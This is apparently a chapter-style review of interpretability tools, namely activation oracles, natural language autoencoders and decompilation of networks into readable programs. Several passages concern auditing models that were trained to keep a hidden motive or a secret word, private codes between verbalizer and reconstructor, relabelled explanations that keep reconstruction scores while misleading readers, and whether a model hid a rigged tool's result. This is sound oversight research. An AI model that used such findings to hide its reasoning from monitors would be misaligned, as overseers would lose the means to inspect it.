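An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by extending LatentQA to more kinds of training question. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders for the activations, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the vector h at each placeholder becomes

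h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the model under study and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Only the direction of v matters. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the oracle adds a copy of v shrunk to length 10, which keeps the result within the range that the oracle can handle.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds:

- questions about instructions that the model had received at the start of a conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
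- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The last kind needs no human labels, because any text already contains the answers. The full set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could report information missing from the text that the model was reading, since researchers already have that text. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then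 gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

These results show that oracles can recover facts stored in a model's weights, but most of the answers were wrong. An oracle also answers whether or not it has evidence, and the question may suggest an answer. Asking "Does the model think the user is Russian?" introduces the idea, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of Russian.

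### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no question or labelled answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the same language model. They leave the first, the target, unchanged and take activations from one of its middle or late layers. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the explanation but not the activation, and a final trained map turns its last internal vector into an estimate of the original activation.

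If h is the activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if guessing the average produces an error of 0.5 and the trained pair produces an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

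The reconstructor makes an ordinary prediction, so training can adjust its weights directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer, however, chooses words one at a time, and a choice between words can't be adjusted smoothly, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It samples explanations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from its starting point.

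If the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produces nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This initial training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

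Because of the warm start, the trained verbalizer also keeps the summaries' short paragraphs and topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. A verbalizer trained on another model's guesses about what a language model thinks may keep producing plausible guesses.

The explanations can still be useful. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools.

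### A planned rhyme and a switch to Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the explanation of the model's activations already mentioned rabbits and the rhyme "habit". The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

To check whether this plan affected the output, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction in activation space. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

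h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

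The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem by asking the model for a random odd number while its instructions include a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and pushed the activation in the resulting direction. This made odd answers more common than a random push did, although the edit did not name any number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

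The second case concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

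This pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found some. This doesn't confirm every sentence in the explanations that led to the discovery, but it is good evidence for the general hypothesis, because the autoencoder's training could not have put those pairs in the data.

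### False details

Many of those sentences are false. One explanation of the rhyme prompt quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such statements confabulations. They found that the rate of false claims about the text stays roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improves.

Explanations get general themes right more often than names, and their false claims are usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims from an explanation harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

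In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on an explanation's details. Using a published autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and measured the effect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive, but the explanations reconstructed well even though most of their details hardly mattered. Paraphrasing them did little harm, whereas hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, which therefore depended mainly on the gist.

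This helps to explain why training doesn't remove false details. If "King Jungjong" and the name of another Korean king lead to almost the same reconstruction, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for choosing the right one. Anyone can catch errors about the text by checking the text, but there is no passage to check when an explanation describes what the model suspects or intends.

### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

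Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that even a perfect reconstruction score would not show that the words mean what they appear to mean.

Suppose a verbalizer writes "The user's first language is Russian", and the reconstructor turns this into a vector close to the original activation. Suppose we then swap "Russian" and "French" wherever they occur in the verbalizer's output, and swap them back before the reconstructor processes the text. The explanation now reads "The user's first language is French". The reconstructor still receives the original sentence and returns the same vector, so the error is the same. But someone who reads the explanation will look for French examples in the training data.

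The proof is a general version of this. Let AV be the verbalizer and σ any relabelling that can be undone, which means that it never turns two different texts into the same one. If the verbalizer's output goes through σ and the reconstructor first applies the inverse, σ⁻¹, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The relabelling therefore leaves every score that depends only on the round trip unchanged. It does change what a person learns from the text, because she reads the words in their ordinary sense. The belief-based criterion for translation would detect the relabelling, since it depends on what such a reader would come to believe. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point without the mathematics in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*: a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

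The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders exchange words like this. The warm start teaches both models ordinary English, and the penalty for drifting makes a wholesale exchange unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording or order. But paraphrasing would not reveal the Russian–French exchange, because a good paraphrase of the relabelled sentence would still contain the word "French".

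Something similar happens in small experiments. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial stories built from templates, where the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, true claims still helped but most of the dependence on false wording disappeared, which showed that the false words had been a private code between the original two models.

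Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how much the meaning of the explanations depends on the warm start. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible explanations and compared it with a standard one. After training, the FVE was almost the same, at 0.68 against 0.70. But a language model rated only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's.

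### Picking out the conversation and telling the truth about it

Since reconstruction can't settle the matter, Denamganaï tested directly whether explanations help a reader recognise true statements. The experiments used published autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, on 96 and 93 real conversations respectively. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts, for example of what the user had asked for. It also wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model then read the autoencoder's explanation and chose the account that fitted it best.

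The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. A reader might do well just by noticing odd wording in the rivals, so Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation. The result of this second test is the floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right explanation closes:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, so the task was not unreasonably hard.

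The explanations did much better on an easier task, in which the false options were accounts of other conversations. Readers that used Qwen's explanations or activations mostly gained between 58% and 74% on it. An explanation is therefore usually good enough to identify the conversation the model was processing, but not to distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one. Private codes don't explain this failure, because both models' explanations failed, while only Gemma's reconstructor decoded its partner's explanations better than an outside reconstructor did, and only in some tests.

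These tests concern facts that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint had caused its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model chose D with the hint but not without it, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the hint suggested the answer the model would have given anyway, so the two kinds of conversation looked alike.

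A linear probe on the activation could distinguish them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions, where guessing would give 0.5. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Readers who relied on the explanations gained at most 8%.

Both experiments used fairly small models and took one explanation from one position in each conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied much larger models and recommend comparing explanations across many positions, which might have helped. Still, the hint experiment is a reason not to treat an omission from a translation as evidence that the activation lacks the information. An activation can contain information that a simple probe can recover but that is missing from its translation.

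### How much to trust an oracle's answer

A confidence score could help distinguish an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to obtain a confidence score on the secret-word task, with four oracles and 20 possible words.

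Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless, because the oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time. In one example, another oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. When Torrielli and colleagues instead sampled 20 answers and measured how often the most common one occurred, the right answer scored 75% and the wrong one 10%.

The most accurate method was forced choice, in which the researcher compares the probabilities the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words instead of having it write a free answer. The AUROC columns in the table show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

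| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Forced choice helps because almost all the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the correct answer. The oracle's written answer often left out information that the oracle had.

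An auditor looking for an unknown motive has to rely on agreement between samples or on the probability of the written answer, because she has no list of 20 candidates. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since an oracle with a strong bias can give the same wrong one 20 times. The method worked well here, but it was tested only on secrets that were single common words.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

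Zhao and colleagues made the translation easier to inspect by splitting it into two steps. They trained a model to rebuild the original text from an activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a researcher can check whether a mistake in an answer was already in that text. They tested the system on one-sentence medical summaries unlike the training texts. When asked for the patient's name, it invented one 10% of the time, while three methods that answer directly from the activation did so 87% to 99% of the time.

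It rarely gave the correct name either (3% of the time), so the improvement came from leaving names out. Further training on preferred reconstructions improved the recovery of general meaning, but it didn't cause the drop in invented names, since the version without that training invented them only 6% of the time. The extra training also made the text more repetitive and lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%. Because the method aims to recover the input text, we shouldn't expect it to reveal much about what the model does with that text.

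Dingeto instead changes the model under study, adding a term to its training that keeps chosen information easy for a linear probe to recover, so that the probe can check the verbalizer's claims. In a test on a small model with 160 million parameters, an adversary inserted lies into explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 (about chance) for a model without the extra training. The method works only for information that someone has chosen in advance, and only if the developer is willing to train the model differently.

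Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, keep the autoencoder but let it use activations from several layers and positions. Their extensions reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. They also found that every test result improved early in training, but that longer training could make some auditing results worse. Training until reconstruction stops improving might therefore produce a less useful translator.

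Auditors also have to decide whether they can reuse a translator after the model changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining, to twelve fine-tuned models that each concealed a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging because the models never wrote the word, but an auditor who read the explanation at only one position would probably have missed it.

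### From an explanation to a finding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using explanations as a source of hypotheses, and one of their audits shows how. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. It may have hidden the discrepancy on purpose, or worked out the answer beforehand and largely ignored the tool.

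The first step is to read the explanations for common themes and form a hypothesis. In this case, the explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it used the tool. A reader can immediately check any claims about the text itself against the text and discard the false ones.

Next, the researcher looks for repetition across tokens. In this audit, the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. Repetition is helpful but limited evidence, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and pass through the same verbalizer, which may make the same mistake each time. Checking every token also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of explanation, and it becomes impractical for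 texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

The hypothesis then needs support from a method that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The researchers traced how features from a sparse autoencoder contributed to the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

Some hypotheses, such as that a model believes it is being tested, can't be checked against an answer from another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to affect this belief. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and the share of conversations in which an explanation mentioned testing rose or fell accordingly on all six sets of tasks. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the share and tended to lower it. These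 results justify comparing the share between sets of prompts, but a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested in 20% of conversations.

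## Reading the weights as a compiled program

A translation describes one activation on one input, so even with a perfect translator we would have to guess what the model computes on inputs nobody has tried. Code-reading is meant to cover those inputs too, and mechanistic interpretability was named for this goal. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term, and OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts that aimed to understand neurons "in terms of their weights". Many researchers now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals.

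### Olah's analogy

Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and extends the comparison to the other parts of a network. A compiled program, or binary, is the file that a compiler produces from source code. The last column of the table below applies his comparison to the XOR network.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | The thirteen stored numbers |
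| Processor | Architecture | The rule "weighted sums, then ReLU, then a weighted sum" |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | The values of h1, h2 and h3 on one input |
| Variable | Neuron or direction in activation space | h2, the excess of x1 + x2 over 1 |

The XOR network even contains what programmers call dead code, since it computes h3 and never uses the result.

Olah's main argument starts from the problem that a large model has too many possible inputs to check. Considering only realistic inputs doesn't help much, because realistic photographs can still vary in far too many ways. Some methods study tiny networks with few inputs, and others, such as LIME, study only the neighbourhood of a single input, but neither approach explains a large model's behaviour in general.

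Programmers have the same problem and solve it by reading code. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, yet a few lines describe what it does to all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour over every input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, but operating systems are very large too, and people often understand them eventually. Olah concludes that we should expect interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and shouldn't expect it to produce a short explanation.

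The argument shows that a description of manageable length exists, but not that anyone could understand it. A program that looks up telephone numbers in a stored directory is also finite, but no account of its answers could be much shorter than the directory. Researchers would have to examine a large model to find out how much of it resembles the adding routine and how much resembles the directory.

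The analogy also suggests starting by identifying the variables. A reader learns very little from y = x + 5 until she knows what x and y stand for, and a binary doesn't even mark where one variable ends and the next begins. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the memory into variables before she can make sense of the instructions. Olah thinks the equivalent task for neural networks, dividing activations into parts that one can understand separately, is arguably the central one. The task is easier for ordinary programs because processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep each item of information in its own bytes. Similarly, a function like the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, makes a network more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron. Many neurons are still polysemantic, however, and represent several features.

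Olah considers variables more important than modules. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the thought of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying".

### What software reverse engineers do

Reverse engineering seldom recovers the complete source code, so the analogy may mislead. Nanda, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering. Turning a binary into assembly language, a readable list of the processor's instructions, is easy. But the file may run to hundreds of megabytes, so experts try to interpret as few instructions as possible. While beginners track every movement of data in memory, experts run the program on many inputs, guess how a programmer would have written it, and read closely only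 the code needed to test the guess.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks serial numbers. Entering a wrong number opens a pop-up window, and the program must call a known system function to display it. The engineer sets the program to pause at every call to that function, enters a wrong number, and sees which functions led to the call that stopped it. In another of Yona's examples, the code that handles incoming images calls a block that multiplies many decimal numbers, which is unusual in most software. An engineer reading this code can infer that the block very probably decompresses images. Engineers call the first method dynamic analysis because it involves running the program, and the second static analysis because it involves reading the instructions without running them. Researchers can similarly study a model's activations as it runs and read its weights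 without running it.

Experts can be selective partly because software does the tedious work. Before a person looks at a large binary, tools such as IDA and Ghidra may run for hours, tracing how control and data pass through it, and then rewrite the assembly as something close to C. Later steps replace familiar patterns with names, so that a confusing run of instructions becomes "copy this string". These tools took decades to develop, and interpretability researchers have nothing as mature.

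A neural network also lacks several things that make a binary readable. Yona's method depends on asking what the programmer would have done, and a network had no programmer. Ordinary software stores text and images in standard formats, but much of the effort in reading a network goes into finding out how it represents its inputs. Nanda calls this a big disanalogy. A compiler also often keeps a single copy of a function that many parts of a program call. A transformer's early layers can't call its later ones, so if it needs the same operation at layer 5 and layer 20, training may have to produce that operation twice, perhaps in different forms.

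The last difference is that networks compute with continuous quantities. Changing one bit of a binary may have no effect or may crash the program, whereas changing one weight slightly tends to alter many outputs by a tiny amount. The parts that a researcher would like to leave out of a readable version usually have a small effect on the outputs too, so the readable version is only approximately right, and someone has to decide how accurate it needs to be.

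### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

Testing whether a method can find the program in a system requires a system whose program is already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand it at every level, from the transistor to the instruction. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed how its 3,510 transistors connect, which allowed an exact simulation of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours" and studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

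They first removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 it prevented all three games from starting. Removing certain others stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations like addition, so it would be careless to conclude that one of them is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The result would also be unlikely to carry over to other games.

The recordings of activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording show are not directly connected with it. They also tested whether regions of the chip influenced each other by checking whether past activity in one improved predictions of activity in another. This correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results,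 but in one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six dimensions, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing. Those are real variables in the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

The study is a warning about inferring a program from activity alone, but it should also worry people who have the weights. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram, and when other researchers grouped the transistors by their connections, the groups didn't explain the processor. An engineer would explain it in levels, with transistors forming logic gates, gates forming adders, and adders forming part of an arithmetic unit. None of the methods looked for such a hierarchy.

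Jonas and Kording note that brains differ from processors and that their simulations covered only the start of each game. They think removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They say the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had thought of it. The last two remarks are encouraging for work on neural networks, where a researcher can choose inputs that isolate one task and specify beforehand what kind of program she is looking for.

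### Programs from recurrent networks

Researchers first did this with recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. If h is the hidden state, x the current item and y the output, then

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

If the hidden state takes only a finite number of values, two lookup tables, one for f and one for g, describe the network completely. Such a system is a finite state machine. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of extracting these machines from recurrent networks to work by Giles, Omlin and others in the 1990s.

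In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process, ending with a finished Python program. Their method, MIPS, searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly in testing. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state, which keeps the network's behaviour the same but can turn messy weights into whole numbers. It then groups the hidden states into clusters, labels each cluster with bits or integers, and looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the resulting lookup tables.

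For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to output and the digit to carry. The program MIPS produced was the method children learn at school. At each step, it takes the next digit of each number and the carry, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), it starts at the right with 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, so with the carry it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The last step outputs that 1, giving 100, or 4.

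Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers, not only those in the tests. By Olah's argument, we should be able to draw this kind of conclusion about untried inputs. However, the proof is about the Python program, and it applies to the network only if both keep giving the same outputs. On much longer numbers, small errors in the network's hidden state could conceivably accumulate until the outputs differ.

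The choice of coordinates greatly affected how readable the programs were. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the coordinate changes produced a program that began with constants such as 198 and 483 and had steps like "−b + c + 190". With the changes, it produced five variables that hold the last five numbers and a line that adds them. The first program would have been Python code almost as opaque as the weights, which supports Olah's emphasis on finding the right variables.

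MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the 30 tasks MIPS failed, the network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't extract a program from it. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers into a lookup table, and no simple formula fitted the result. MIPS also failed on reporting the most frequent number so far, because the networks tracked it with a continuous quantity instead of a limited set of states.

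### RASP and Tracr

A transformer's attention heads read from all the earlier positions at once instead of passing a single state along a list, so a readable program for it needs different basic operations. RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations modelled on those of a transformer. One selects positions, another combines the information at those positions, and others transform each position separately.

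In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the programs are known, researchers can use these networks to test interpretation methods, much as they have used the 6502 microprocessor to test methods from neuroscience. Several groups have tried to recover the original programs from Tracr's networks. Success is encouraging but limited evidence that a method would work on trained networks, because Tracr builds its networks to mirror a program and training might produce something quite different.

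### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They write the programs in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), their own dialect of RASP. Each program starts with two variables, token and pos, and builds everything else with four operations. For every position i, token(i) is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol is there, and pos(i) marks the position in the same way.

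*Select* gives a score to every pair of positions. For a position i and an earlier or equal position s, it takes one variable q from i and another variable k from s, and combines them with a matrix A:

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

If A is the identity matrix and both variables are token, the score is 1 when the two positions hold the same symbol and 0 otherwise.

*Aggregate* adds up any number of selectors, turns the totals into proportions that sum to one, and averages a variable w in those proportions:

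v(i) = Σ a(i, s) w(s), where a(i, s) = exp α(i, s) / Σ exp α(i, s′)

Both sums run over the positions up to i. *Element-wise operations* apply a function at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP does. *Project* multiplies a variable by a matrix to score each possible output symbol.

To see how a transformer becomes such a program, take one attention head in the first layer. The residual stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are the model's stored vectors for symbols and positions. If Q and K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, and t and p stand for token and pos, the score between positions i and s is

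[Q(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)]ᵀ [K(E tₛ + P pₛ)]

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one each for symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term is a selector. The first is tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tₛ. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each symbol, so a single entry gives how strongly an "a" attends to a "b", for example. Its rows and columns don't correspond to the dimensions of the residual stream, which mean nothing individually. Rotating the stream and adjusting the other matrices to match would leave EᵀQᵀKE unchanged.

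One step in a real transformer prevents this multiplication. Before each attention part and MLP, the model rescales the stream using layer normalisation:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are stored weights. Because σ depends on the whole vector, the contributions of symbol and position can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing γ/√(σ² + ε) with a fixed multiplier γ′ has a negligible effect on the model's behaviour. They prove that, if the replacement is exact, some D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer on every input up to the model's maximum length, and they show how to construct that program from the weights.

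### Sixteen million lines reduced to three

The exact program is usually far too long to read. Every head makes a new version of every existing variable, so in a model with four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by five. Handling the MLP's effect on each variable separately then doubles that number. The two starting variables become 2,000 before the fourth layer, where each of the four heads needs a selector for every pair, for a total of 16 million selectors. The complete translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model that does the same task.

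Huang and colleagues shorten the program by intervention. They attach an adjustable gate to each part and train the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's while leaving as few gates open as possible. They remove parts that make no difference or replace them with a constant. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first test groups of lines and later expand the groups that remain. They also fit the fixed multipliers for layer normalisation.

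They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library of simple ones, such as "the same symbol" or "the position just before". If no entry fits, they push a matrix towards a few whole-number values, or inspect what a function returns for various inputs.

A program counts as a success if it matches the model on at least 90% of random test inputs. To match on an input, it has to make the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues vary the pressure to close gates, which gives programs of different lengths, and keep the shortest one that passes. Both models for the most frequent character reduced to three-line programs, which compute each symbol's share of the string and favour the symbol with the largest. MIPS failed on a similar task, but D-RASP can express this one because its variables can hold any real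 number.

Another model had learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program, with the variables renamed, is:

```
shares  = aggregate(selectors: none, values: token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores  = project(allowed, matrix: identity)
answer  = sigmoid(scores)
```

With no selectors, every earlier position gets equal weight, so the first line computes what share of the string consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every string. The second line turns these shares into three decisions:

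- another opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share
- a closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets
- the string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker lets the model convert proportions into counts. Averaging gives the model only proportions, but the limit of four applies to a count of brackets. Since the marker occurs exactly once, its share is one divided by the length, and the model can use that share as a unit. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open.

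The program still contains part of the neural network. No library function replaced the operation in the second line, so people worked out the three decisions by examining that operation's outputs on sample inputs.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least one model still worked on the longer strings, and the method found programs for these models. On three other tasks, no model did, and the method found no programs. They also trained models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The method succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which a model generalised to longer strings, and for none of the other 3.

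Huang and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. A model that has learned such a program can apply it at any length. If a model has instead learned many separate heuristics that happen to work on short strings, there is no short program to recover. They therefore regard these failures as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method.

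We should be careful with this reasoning, because it could excuse any failure. The test may also be part of the difficulty, since it includes long strings on which these models make mistakes, and a program would have to reproduce those mistakes. To check this, Huang and colleagues tried matching the models only at the lengths used in training. Some could then be decompiled, but others still couldn't, even though they were accurate at those lengths. This is better evidence that their workings really are tangled. Decompilation also failed on five languages where models generalised, so the connection between generalising and being decompilable isn't perfect. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program if, for example, layer normalisation doesn't behave as assumed.

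When it works, the recovered program is more general than the circuits that other researchers extract from transformers. A circuit is a diagram of which components affect which others, usually for one sentence template and one length. The bracket program applies to strings of every length the model can process. However, these models were small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and each had learned a single task with a known exact rule. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, which has learned grammar and facts about the world, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. One of the programs they recovered copies a string by finding the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same.

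### Can anyone read a large model this way?

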